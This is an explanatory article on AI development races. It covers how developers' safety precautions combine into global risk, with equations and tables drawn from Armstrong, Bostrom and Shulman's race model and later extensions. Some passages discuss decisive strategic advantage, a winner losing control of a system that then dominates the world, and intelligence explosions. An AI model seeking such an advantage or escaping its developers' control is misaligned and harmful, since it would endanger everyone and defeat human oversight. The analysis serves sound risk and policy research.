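# How far the leading AI developer's caution determines global risk

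## How separate developers' precautions add up to global safety

Several companies, some with government backing, are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). Many researchers think that a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe reaching far beyond the company that built it, either because its builders lose control of it or someone uses it to do harm deliberately. A developer can make this less likely by testing a system thoroughly before release and keeping it contained until then. But these precautions cost money and delay the release, and the delay is the bigger problem for a developer competing to be first.

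Each developer chooses its own precautions, but the resulting risk falls on everyone. Some mathematical models of AI races assume that only the leading developer matters, so the world is safe if the most capable system is safe. But every developer near the front may add risk of its own, or the least careful developer able to build a dangerous system may determine the risk for everyone. Which of these is right affects whom a regulator should watch and whether a careful company makes the world safer by racing ahead of careless ones.

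### Safety as a public good

Economists would call protection from such a catastrophe a public good. Scott Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) defines a public good as one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop anyone from using. His example is star-gazing. When a town dims its lights, everyone nearby sees more stars, including residents who would not have paid for it.

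If a laboratory prevents a global AI disaster by keeping a dangerous system under control, it protects its competitors' employees as much as its own, but it cannot charge its competitors for that protection. The laboratory therefore pays the whole cost of the precaution and receives only a small part of the benefit. It will tend to invest too little in safety and prefer to rely on its competitors' precautions, which economists call free-riding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free-riding as an obstacle to collective investment in AI safety, along with shareholder pressure on companies that sincerely intend to be careful.

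Within one country, a government can deal with this through taxes and regulation. Barrett points out that no world government can do the same for public goods that cross borders, so countries have to supply them voluntarily, through arrangements that each member has its own reasons to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which records points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, concludes that coalitions are often better placed to address AI risks than single companies or countries. Whether such a coalition needs everyone or only one well-chosen member depends on how contributions combine.

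### Four aggregation rules

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total supply of a public good need not be the sum of what each person contributes, although economists had long assumed it was. The aggregation rule is the way individual contributions combine into the total. Below, $s_i$ stands for the contribution of participant $i$ and $S$ for the total.

The plain sum, $S = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n$, works well for climate change because warming depends on total emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in Canada does as much good as one avoided in China.

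Under a weakest-link rule, the total equals the smallest contribution, $S = \min_i s_i$. Smallpox eradication followed this rule, because success everywhere else could not make up for failure in one place. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* points out that the disease would still be around if nobody had isolated that patient and vaccinated the people he had met.

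Under a best-shot rule, total safety equals the largest contribution, $S = \max_i s_i$. The usual example is deflecting an asteroid, where a second mission adds nothing once one country has knocked it off course.

Finally, in a weighted sum, $S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$, some contributors count for more than others. For example, a filter on a factory upwind of a town reduces smoke over the town more than the same filter on a factory downwind.

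The rule matters because it changes each participant's incentives. Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with an island where each resident builds a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in at the lowest point. A resident who skimps floods himself along with everyone else, and he gains nothing by relying on his neighbours. Under best-shot, everyone can do nothing and hope that somebody else acts. Hirshleifer therefore found that the shortfall is smaller under weakest-link than under the plain sum, and larger under best-shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments where people contributed in sequence, and the results strongly supported the theory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply the point to AI. Citing Buchholz and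 Sandler's 2021 survey of public goods, they say that developers will supply less safety if it adds up like cuts in carbon emissions than if it works like a dyke.

Barrett, whose book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) is built around much the same distinctions, is more optimistic about goods that need only one good effort. If a single country would gain more than the whole cost of providing such a good, it will probably pay for everything itself, and stopping an asteroid on course for Earth easily meets that condition. This is compatible with Hirshleifer's result, which concerns how far supply falls short of the ideal and doesn't rule out one country finding the job worth doing alone. Still, Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, notes that governments would rather leave even these costs to some other country able to bear them.

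The number of participants matters too. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes computer security, where a system's reliability depends on several people's efforts. If reliability depends on total effort, the person with the highest ratio of value to cost of effort does all the work, and the others free-ride. If it depends on the minimum effort, the person with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is. When more people are drawn from the same population, the highest ratio tends to rise and the lowest tends to fall, so a bigger group is more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. By the same logic, a new entrant in the AI race could increase or reduce global safety, depending on which case applies.

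One objection to the island story partly applies to AI. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a resident could build a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland boundary, and stay dry whatever his neighbour did. Similarly, a bank can harden its own computers against AI-assisted attacks, and to that extent its safety doesn't depend on others. It is much harder to see how anyone could protect only themselves from a system that has escaped control worldwide. The aggregation rules are accurate only for dangers that nobody can protect themselves from alone.

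### The leader-determined rule

None of the four formulas contains the developers' capabilities. To bring them in, suppose that developer $i$ has reached capability $c_i$ and takes care $s_i$, where care means the precautions it takes at that level of capability, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The leader-determined rule is

$$S = s_L, \quad \text{where } L = \arg\max_i c_i.$$

In words: find the developer with the highest capability and read off its care. Everybody else's care drops out. "Leader-determined" is a label of convenience and not an established term, but the assumption itself is familiar from the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the winner's precautions alone decide whether disaster follows. (Emery and colleagues think this extreme, and give the winner's care a weight $\gamma$ in a weighted sum; $\gamma = 1$ brings the leader-determined rule back.)

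In this example, developer A has capability 10 and care 0.6, B has capability 9 and care 0.9, and C has capability 5 and care 0.2. The table gives global safety under each rule, first with these values and then after each of two separate changes. The average is a weighted sum with equal weights.

| Rule | As things stand | C raises its care to 0.8 | B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
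| Best-shot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Leader-determined | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

When C quadruples its care, the weakest-link total triples, because A is now the weakest, and the average rises by a third. The leader-determined total stays the same. Campaigning to reform C would be the best use of a safety advocate's time if global safety depends on the weakest developer, but would achieve nothing if it depends on the leader, unless C later took the lead.

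The pattern reverses when B overtakes A. If B reaches capability 11 and nobody changes any precaution, safety under the leader-determined rule jumps from 0.6 to 0.9, while the other three totals stay the same. If C had made the breakthrough instead, safety would have dropped to 0.2. The switch is also abrupt. B's care has no effect on the result at capability 9.99 but fully determines it at 10.01, and at exactly 10 the formula gives no answer because there are two leaders. Real danger presumably doesn't behave quite like that, so the rule is at best an idealisation of a race with a clear front-runner.

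The leader-determined rule cannot be reduced to any of the older rules. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction published two years after his original paper of the same title, gives a more general formula that ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and adds them up with a weight for each rank. Equal weights of one give the plain sum, putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives weakest-link, and putting it all on the largest gives best-shot. If A and B swap their levels of care, so that A has 0.9 and B has 0.6, the ranked list is still 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, and every formula of this type returns the same total as before. The leader-determined total, however, rises from 0.6 to 0.9. No choice of weights can reproduce that rise, because the leader-determined rule ranks developers by capability rather than by contribution.

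The leader-determined total equals the best-shot total when the leader is the most careful developer, and the weakest-link total when the leader is the least careful. Otherwise it lies between the two. This makes it hard to tell from events which rule holds. A disaster caused by a leader that was also the least careful developer would fit the leader-determined and weakest-link rules equally well. Only cases in which the leader and the least careful developer are different companies can distinguish those two rules.

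Under this rule only the leader's care counts, so followers (developers in the race but not in front) have little reason to be careful for the world's sake unless they expect to take the lead. The leader has nobody to free-ride on, but it may still not be careful enough. By the logic of Varian's model, it will stop adding precautions once the next one would leave it worse off, even if everyone else would benefit. New entrants matter only if they get to the front. If care and capability were unrelated, adding more entrants would not change expected safety, because the leader would still be a random draw from the same population. But the two may be related, since precautions take time and may slow a developer down.

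### Care and restraint

A developer can also reduce risk through restraint, which means advancing capability more slowly than it could. Restraint adds up across separate developers differently from care.

Barrett has a separate category, "mutual restraint", for goods whose supply depends on countries not doing something, such as using or testing nuclear weapons. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, reproduces his table and sorts the parts of the AI problem into its categories. Grace puts working out how to make a very powerful system safe under "single best effort", Barrett's term for best-shot, and puts avoiding a race, and a grab for its spoils, under mutual restraint. Single best effort is a plausible category for safety knowledge, which one laboratory can discover and everyone can then use. It does not cover care, because a laboratory may know a good method and not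 apply it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* raises this concern, noting that some incidents may persist even though established best practice could have prevented them.

To see how restraint adds up, suppose that risk depends only on the frontier, meaning the highest capability that any developer has reached, whether or not it has released the system. Let $K$ be a capability that every contender could have reached by now at full speed, and measure each one's restraint as its distance below that level, $r_i = K - c_i$. Then

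$$K - \max_i c_i = \min_i (K - c_i) = \min_i r_i.$$

Global restraint follows a weakest-link rule, so the world has held back only as much as the leading developer, which has held back least.

With $K = 12$, the restraint of A, B and C is 2, 3 and 7, and the world's is 2. If A had stopped at capability 7, its own restraint would have been 5, but the world's would have risen only to 3, because B would still have gone to 9. C's score of 7 represents restraint only if C could have reached 12. A developer that advances as fast as it can and still trails far behind shows no restraint, but it doesn't undo anyone else's either, so the weakest link is the least restrained of the developers able to reach the frontier.

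The claim that global safety follows the leader, rather than a weakest-link or best-shot rule, therefore holds only for care. Under the leader-determined rule, a leader can supply all the care that counts while it stays in front, but it can't supply restraint alone because others can pass it. Barrett's table lists enforcement as a difficulty for mutual restraint but normally not for a single best effort, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that countries might sign safety agreements while secretly carrying on. Grace offers a more hopeful precedent in the taboo on nuclear weapons. No country has used them in war since 1945, even when doing so would have brought a military advantage.

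The same event can also move care and restraint in opposite directions. Suppose A, worried about the risks, stops at capability 10, and B carries on to 11. The world's restraint falls from 2 to 1, while the leader's care rises from 0.6 to 0.9. People are safer afterwards only if B's extra precautions remove more danger than the extra capability adds. If C had carried on to 11 instead, restraint would have fallen by the same amount, and the leader's care would have fallen to 0.2.

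## The view that the winner's care decides

The leader-determined rule appears in its purest form in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. The report models how far competition would push AI developers to skimp on safety, and a journal version followed in 2016. Its model is still a starting point for newer ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites it for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

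### How the race works

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c_i$, drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and $\mu$. Each team then chooses its care $s_i$, from 0 to 1, and its score is $c_i - s_i$. The team with the highest score builds the first AI and wins.

Each unit of care lowers a team's score by one unit, and $\mu$ determines how much this affects who wins. With $\mu = 0.1$, a team that abandons all its precautions is sure to beat any fully careful rival, however talented. With $\mu = 10$, abandoning them usually doesn't change who wins. Armstrong and colleagues think that $\mu$ depends largely on the technology, although research could be steered towards approaches in which recklessness gives little advantage.

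Once the winner has built its AI, disaster strikes with probability $1 - s$, where $s$ is the winner's care. The losers' care has no effect. A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. Governments could come close to $e = 1$, though this may sound far-fetched for companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

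Armstrong and colleagues predict how careful the teams will be by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. They imagine the teams reaching this equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

### What the teams know about each other

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that research groups know what resources they have, but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will produce it.

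Suppose all the teams take the same care $s$, so that each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team cuts its care by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning rather than losing is worth $s - (1-e)s = es$ to it, so the cut gains it $\varepsilon es/\mu$. The cut also costs it $\varepsilon/n$, because it might have won anyway and its win is now less safe. Care settles where the gain equals the cost, or at 1 if that point lies higher:

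$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{en}\right).$$

The probability of disaster is $1 - s$. The gain from cutting corners grows with $s$, because a win is worth more when it is likely to be safe. So teams are more tempted to cut corners when all of them are very careful.

Now let each team know its own capability $x$, but nobody else's. In equilibrium the most capable team always wins, so a team wins with probability $(x/\mu)^{n-1}$. Balancing gain against cost as before gives

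$$\frac{e(n-1)\,s(x)}{1 - s'(x)} = x, \quad \text{and so} \quad s(x) = \min\left(1, \frac{x}{en - e + 1}\right),$$

where $s'(x)$ is the rate at which care rises with capability. Weak teams take the biggest risks in this case. They have little chance of winning, so they lose little by making an unlikely win more dangerous. Averaging over all possible draws, the probability of disaster is

$$\begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mu n}{(n+1)(en-e+1)} & \text{if } \mu < en-e+1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{(en-e+1)^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

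The last case, in which every team knows every capability, matters most for the leader-determined rule. Let $\Delta$ be the lead, and suppose the leader takes care $s_L$. The runner-up can win by taking slightly less care than $s_L - \Delta$. Its payoff is then about $s_L - \Delta$, the chance that its own win is safe. If it lets the leader win, it gets $(1-e)s_L$. Overtaking pays only if $s_L - \Delta > (1-e)s_L$, which simplifies to $s_L > \Delta/e$. The leader can therefore take care up to $\Delta/e$ without tempting the runner-up to overtake, and in equilibrium it takes exactly that much:

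$$s_L = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's care is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the runner-up closes half the gap, the leader's care falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%, although neither team has become more reckless by nature. The leader's care determines the risk, and the runner-up's own precautions don't affect it, but a close runner-up leaves the leader little choice about how much care to take.

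The runner-up is not cautious either. The leader's care stops at $\Delta/e$ only because the runner-up is ready to pass the leader, so the runner-up's care must be $\Delta/e - \Delta$. In the first example that is 0.2, half the leader's. People seem to react to their position in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option. Each player's risk fell only on that player, so the experiment tests the pressure to catch up but not the risk of a shared disaster.

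Averaged over all draws, the probability of disaster with public information is

$$\begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} & \text{if } \mu < e \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \dfrac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

### What the formulas predict

The table shows the risk of disaster that these formulas give for two and five teams, at two levels of enmity.

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | $\mu$ | No information | Private information | Public information |
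|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The first row is easy to check by hand. With no information, each team takes care $1/2$. With private information, a team's care is half its capability, and the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1 averages $2/3$, so the winner's care averages $1/3$. With public information, the winner's care equals its lead, which also averages $1/3$. The last two cases therefore give the same average risk, but the risk is highest when both teams are weak if information is private, and when their capabilities are close if it is public.

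Doubling $\mu$ makes every race safer, but it helps less when information is public. The average lead doubles to $2/3$, but care can't go above 1, so any lead beyond that point adds no safety. The difference widens as $\mu$ grows. With private information, the risk falls roughly as $1/\mu^n$, because danger requires all the teams to be weak at once. With public information, it falls only as $1/\mu$, because one rival close to the leader is enough.

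Extra competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams drawn from the same range instead of two, the average lead shrinks from $\mu/3$ to $\mu/6$. The exception occurs under private information when $\mu$ is high, because the best of five teams is then rarely weak enough to take risks. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 4$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Armstrong and colleagues don't think this is much of a reason to split teams up, since the new teams would have to forget each other's capabilities. They would rather see teams merge.

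Lowering enmity always reduces the risk. In the public case, halving it has the same effect as doubling $\mu$, which is why 42% appears twice in that column. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and forming joint projects, all of which are probably easier to influence than the technology itself.

Their most surprising finding is that the teams are safest when they know nothing. If the teams do have information, whether it is safer public or private depends on the numbers. Public information is safer in the fifth row and more dangerous in the sixth. Secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) don't accept that only the winner's care matters, but in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* they also find that revealing capabilities can either raise or lower risk. It can lower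 risk because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

### Why only the first system might matter

All of these calculations rest on the unproven assumption that the losers' care can be ignored. Whether it can depends on how powerful the first system would be. The case for ignoring it depends on what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely.

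*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why people expect advanced AI to provide a decisive military advantage, before arguing that states shouldn't race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. On the view it describes, AGI could automate most or all labour, and large groups of such systems working together could then speed up technological and economic progress enormously. The resulting technological and economic superiority would become military superiority. In *the free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise expects whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to have a decisive military advantage.

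If the winner keeps control of such a system, it can stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, by force if necessary. A loser's poor precautions then don't matter because the loser never finishes. If the winner loses control, the system itself may have the decisive advantage, and the runner-up's precautions would come too late to help. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a reason to expect the winner to lose control. It argues that making AI do what its operators intend would normally take a lot of trial and error, and that humanity has no room for error here.

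The claim that a careful winner makes the world safe depends on much more than the claim that a careless winner causes disaster. A winner careless enough to lose control of a world-threatening system causes a disaster no matter how far behind its nearest rival is. Being careful makes only the winner's own system safe. The winner can make the world safe if it also stops the runner-up before the runner-up finishes its own system.

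Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer to reach AGI will be able to dominate its rivals. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels and see no reason why a developer at any given level should be able to dominate a rival one level behind. Domination might require being at level 30 while everyone else is at level 15. A lead that large would be hard to build and keep, since rivals could steal the leading model, train their own systems on its outputs, or sabotage the project. Catastrophe could also come long after the first AGI appears, even if that first system is safe.

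In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) answers an earlier version of this view. The sceptics he addresses expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing continuously and coalitions forming against whichever one pulls ahead. He argues from historical cases that one project could still gain a decisive advantage under gradual progress, though he presents this as one argument among many.

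These doubts are strongest in the cases where the model predicts the most danger. With public information, most of the danger comes from close races, because a developer with a small lead can't take much care without risking that lead. But in a close race, the first system is also least likely to settle everything, because somebody else will have one nearly as good soon afterwards. The assumption that only the winner's care matters is much more plausible when the lead is big, and in that case the model predicts a careful winner.

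The winner-only rule could still hold if there were an intelligence explosion. If AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, a lead of weeks might become an enormous one before the runner-up can respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no state or company would hold the advantage. This is a good argument against racing but a much weaker one against the winner-only rule, because if the first explosion is the one that gets out of control, the care of the developer who started it matters more than anything else.

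### Who counts as the winner

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score wins, and a team can raise its score by being careless. The paper's first footnote addresses the objection that a reckless loser might cause the disaster. If another team takes fewer precautions and gets a disastrous AI first, that team is the winner.

For example, suppose that team A has capability 0.9 and takes care 0.8, while team B has capability 0.6 and takes care 0.1. A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.5, so B wins, and the probability of disaster is 90%. Someone who inspected only the more capable team would have put the probability at 20%.

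Part of the winner-only rule is therefore true by definition. If an obscure, reckless company built the first AI and caused a catastrophe, the rule would still hold, because that company would be the winner. A disaster caused by the second system after a safe first one could refute the rule, but the model excludes this case by ending the race when somebody wins.

The previous section's version of the rule, which uses the developer with the highest capability, is easier to apply. It also matches the model's results in all three equilibria, since the most capable team wins each time. But that is only because the teams are otherwise identical, with the same enmity and the same understanding of the risk, and each responds perfectly to the others. A team that underestimates the danger, or hates its rivals more than they hate it, can win without being the most capable, as B did. Armstrong and colleagues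 mention unequal enmities as a possible refinement but don't pursue it.

A regulator therefore cannot use the rule to decide in advance which teams to watch. A team that drops all its precautions will beat the leader if its capability is above $c_L - s_L$, where $c_L$ is the leader's capability and $s_L$ is the leader's care. If the leader's care is 0.8, every team within 0.8 of its capability could win this way, but if its care is 0.1, only its closest rivals could. The more careful the leader is, the more followers the regulator has to worry about, which is a problem for any plan to make the world safe by supervising one very careful company.

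### Later models

Later researchers changed much of this model but mostly kept the special role of the winner. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single choice of care with a race of many steps, in which teams that ignore safety move faster. When the final prize is close and skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, two competing teams tend to end up unsafe even at disaster probabilities between 33% and 78%, where both would be better off if both were safe. With five teams the upper limit rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless team, and that team wins. The winner is then also the least careful developer, so the risk is the same under the leader-determined and weakest-link rules.

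However, this model doesn't fit global disaster well, because in the main version only the unsafe team suffers when things go wrong. In a supplement, Han and colleagues let the losses spread to safe teams and found that this made little difference in short races. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) come closer to the original rule in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. They assume that disaster becomes more likely the more often the winning team, or teams if several finish together, omitted safety requirements. But in their payoffs, too, only those who took the risk bear the loss.

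Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, keep the 2013 model intact and use it to test a policy. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away a share $\tau$ of any enormous profits from AI. Losing becomes less painful, since part of the winner's prize goes to causes that the losers also value. If $d$ measures how bad a developer thinks those donations are, on the same scale as enmity, the clause multiplies effective enmity by

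$$\lambda = \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

The winner's care rises from $\Delta/e$ to $\Delta/(\lambda e)$, up to the usual limit of 1. With $e = 1$, a lead of 0.2, half the profits pledged and $d = 0.2$, it rises from 0.2 to 0.36. If developers pledge all their profits, effective enmity disappears and the winner is fully careful. Getting the winner to pay would be difficult. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. This is most likely if the first system really is decisive, so the policy would be hardest to enforce in the situation where the winner-only rule is most convincing.

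Models of races between states also assume a decisive winner, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether any state would stop racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first state to reach AGI takes everything, and finds that states race however large the catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that pausing can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival.

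Their formulas give the point at which pausing becomes the better choice for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology. If one state pauses, the other does best to pause too once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If one races, the other does best to pause only when that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between those two ratios, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

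Roussel and colleagues assume that the race stops as soon as one state develops superintelligence, so the safety of the outcome depends entirely on the winner's choice. They concede that in reality the loser might carry on and build its own, which would change both the states' choices and the probability of losing control.

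## The view that every developer near the front adds risk

If the loser of a race can also cause a disaster, its care matters too. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager adapted the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to account for this. Their article, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Conflict Resolution* and covers dangerous military technologies in general. Emery and colleagues circulated an earlier draft in 2022 that deals specifically with AI.

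### The winner's weight

Two states compete as in the older model, and a state's performance is again its capability minus its care. Global safety is now a weighted sum:

$$S = \gamma\, s_{\text{winner}} + (1-\gamma)\, s_{\text{loser}}.$$

The winner's weight $\gamma$ runs from 0.5, where both states' care counts equally, to 1, where the loser's care doesn't count. If the winner's care is 0.9 and the loser's is 0.2, global safety is 0.9 when $\gamma = 1$ and 0.55 when $\gamma = 0.5$. The model excludes values below 0.5 because a state that fails to build the technology is unlikely to add more risk than the state that builds it.

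The other change is that luck affects who wins. If the states' performances are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first state wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-m(k_1-k_2))},$$

where $m$ is decisiveness. At $m = 0$ the race is a coin toss. A performance advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at $m = 5$ and 73% at $m = 10$, and as $m$ grows without limit the better performer becomes certain to win. The winner-only model is the special case where $\gamma = 1$ and decisiveness is unlimited.

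Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately, and it soon spent enormous sums and gave safety a smaller share of its attention. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which could explain the change equally well.

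Luck matters for oversight even if only the winner's care affects safety, because a regulator has to act before anyone knows who will win. Suppose one developer has a performance advantage of 0.1 and $m = 5$. Even with $\gamma = 1$, the follower has a 38% chance of winning, so its care has 38% of the weight in expected safety. With $\gamma = 0.75$, that rises to 44%. The winner-only rule therefore justifies watching only the leader if the race is decisive enough that the leader will almost certainly win.

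### What makes the loser's care count

Emery and colleagues connect $\gamma$ to how suddenly the final advance comes. If several developers have fairly safe systems and one of them discovers an algorithm that immediately produces transformative AI, $\gamma$ could be close to 1, provided the others can copy a safe version. If capability rises gradually instead, the losers will be nearly as capable as the winner when the race ends, and their systems could do nearly as much harm. With $n$ developers, $\gamma$ would then be closer to $1/n$, so each developer's care would count about equally.

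The published article gives a different justification, which is that a race often involves many tests. The United States, for example, failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded about two months later. If every test of a dangerous technology carries some risk, the eventual loser endangers everyone before the race ends. This answers part of the argument from decisive strategic advantage, because a winner powerful enough to shut down its rivals can prevent their future accidents but can't undo the risks they took during the race.

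However, an early test endangers the whole world only if the system can already cause a global disaster. Even many careless tests by a developer far behind the frontier add little to this risk. Both arguments for a low $\gamma$ therefore apply mainly to developers near the front, and neither provides an estimate of $\gamma$ for AI.

### Why the race gets more dangerous

Sharing responsibility for safety between the winner and the loser makes disaster more likely in this model. The calculation is simplest when neither state knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, both states take care

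$$s = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\mu\,[\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-e)]}{2eQ}\right),$$

where $e$ is enmity and $Q$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with decisiveness. With $\gamma = 1$ and unlimited decisiveness, $Q = 1$ and the formula reduces to $\mu/2e$, the result for two teams in the older model.

The term in square brackets shows how much a state values its own care. The state has an even chance of winning. If it wins, its care counts with weight $\gamma$. If it loses, its care counts with weight $1-\gamma$, but it values a rival's safe success at only $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. With $e = 0.9$, the bracket equals 1 when $\gamma = 1$ and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$ when $\gamma = 0.5$. Equilibrium care is therefore 0.55 times as high when both sides' care counts equally as when only the winner's counts.

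This holds only while care is below its maximum. If the formula would give 2 without the cap, multiplying by 0.55 gives 1.1, and both states are still fully careful.

The table applies the formula with $\mu = 1.44$ and $e = 0.9$, the values Emery-Xu and colleagues use in their simulations. With them, $Q$ is about 0.81 for $m = 5$ and 0.90 for $m = 10$.

| Winner's weight $\gamma$ | Risk of disaster, $m = 5$ | Risk of disaster, $m = 10$ | Risk of disaster, unlimited $m$ |
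|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 51% | 56% |

In the top row, making a fairly random race perfectly decisive raises the risk from 1% to 20%. In the first column, halving the winner's weight raises the risk to 46%.

Both states take the same care here, so the whole increase comes from each counting less of the benefit of its own precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect. A footnote in their article gives an example from air pollution. Since 1985, countries have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions, and the suggested reason is that a country keeps much more of the benefit of its own sulphur cuts.

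When states know their own capability, there is another cause. The loser usually has less capability than the winner, and weak states tend to take more risks. This is easy to work out for $\mu = 1$, $e = 1$ and unlimited decisiveness, where a state with capability $x$ takes care

$$s(x) = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,x.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this gives the older model's 67% risk, with care averaging 1/3 for the winner and 1/6 for the loser. If both states' care counted equally and neither changed its behaviour, average safety would be 1/4, and the risk would rise to 75% solely because the loser is less careful. But both states also cut their care from half of their capability to a third, which raises the risk to 83%. Each cause therefore accounts for half of the increase in this example.

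When enmity is lower, though, even a weak state that expects to lose has a reason to be careful, because its own care protects it after a rival's victory. Moderately strong states then take the biggest risks, and since they win more often than weak ones, the race still becomes more dangerous. If each state also knows the other's capability, the model has no simple formula, but in simulations at $m = 5$ and $m = 10$ the risk again falls steadily as $\gamma$ rises from 0.5 to 1.

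Other things equal, the world is safer when only the leader's caution matters than when every developer's does, even though a single point of failure may sound worse than several. A leader who knows that everything depends on its own system has the strongest reason to make that system safe.

For AI, other things may not be equal, and this could make the difference larger. If success depends on stumbling on an unknown algorithm, the race is unpredictable, so $m$ is low, and a sudden discovery would make $\gamma$ high, which is the safest corner of the table. If progress comes gradually from training known kinds of systems with more computing power, $m$ is high and $\gamma$ is low, which is the most dangerous corner. Emery and colleagues also mention a mixed case in which developers scale up known methods and transformative abilities appear suddenly at a certain size.

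A surprise breakthrough might still be less safe than this suggests. The model assumes that developers know which precautions work, but they may not know this after a surprise.

### Adding up the hazards

A weighted sum with weights that add up to 1 is a slightly odd way to represent shared danger, because it captures how developers share responsibility but leaves out the extra danger of having more systems. If two developers each have a care level of 0.8, global safety is 0.8 whatever $\gamma$ is, the same as if there were only one developer. But if two independent systems each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 36%.

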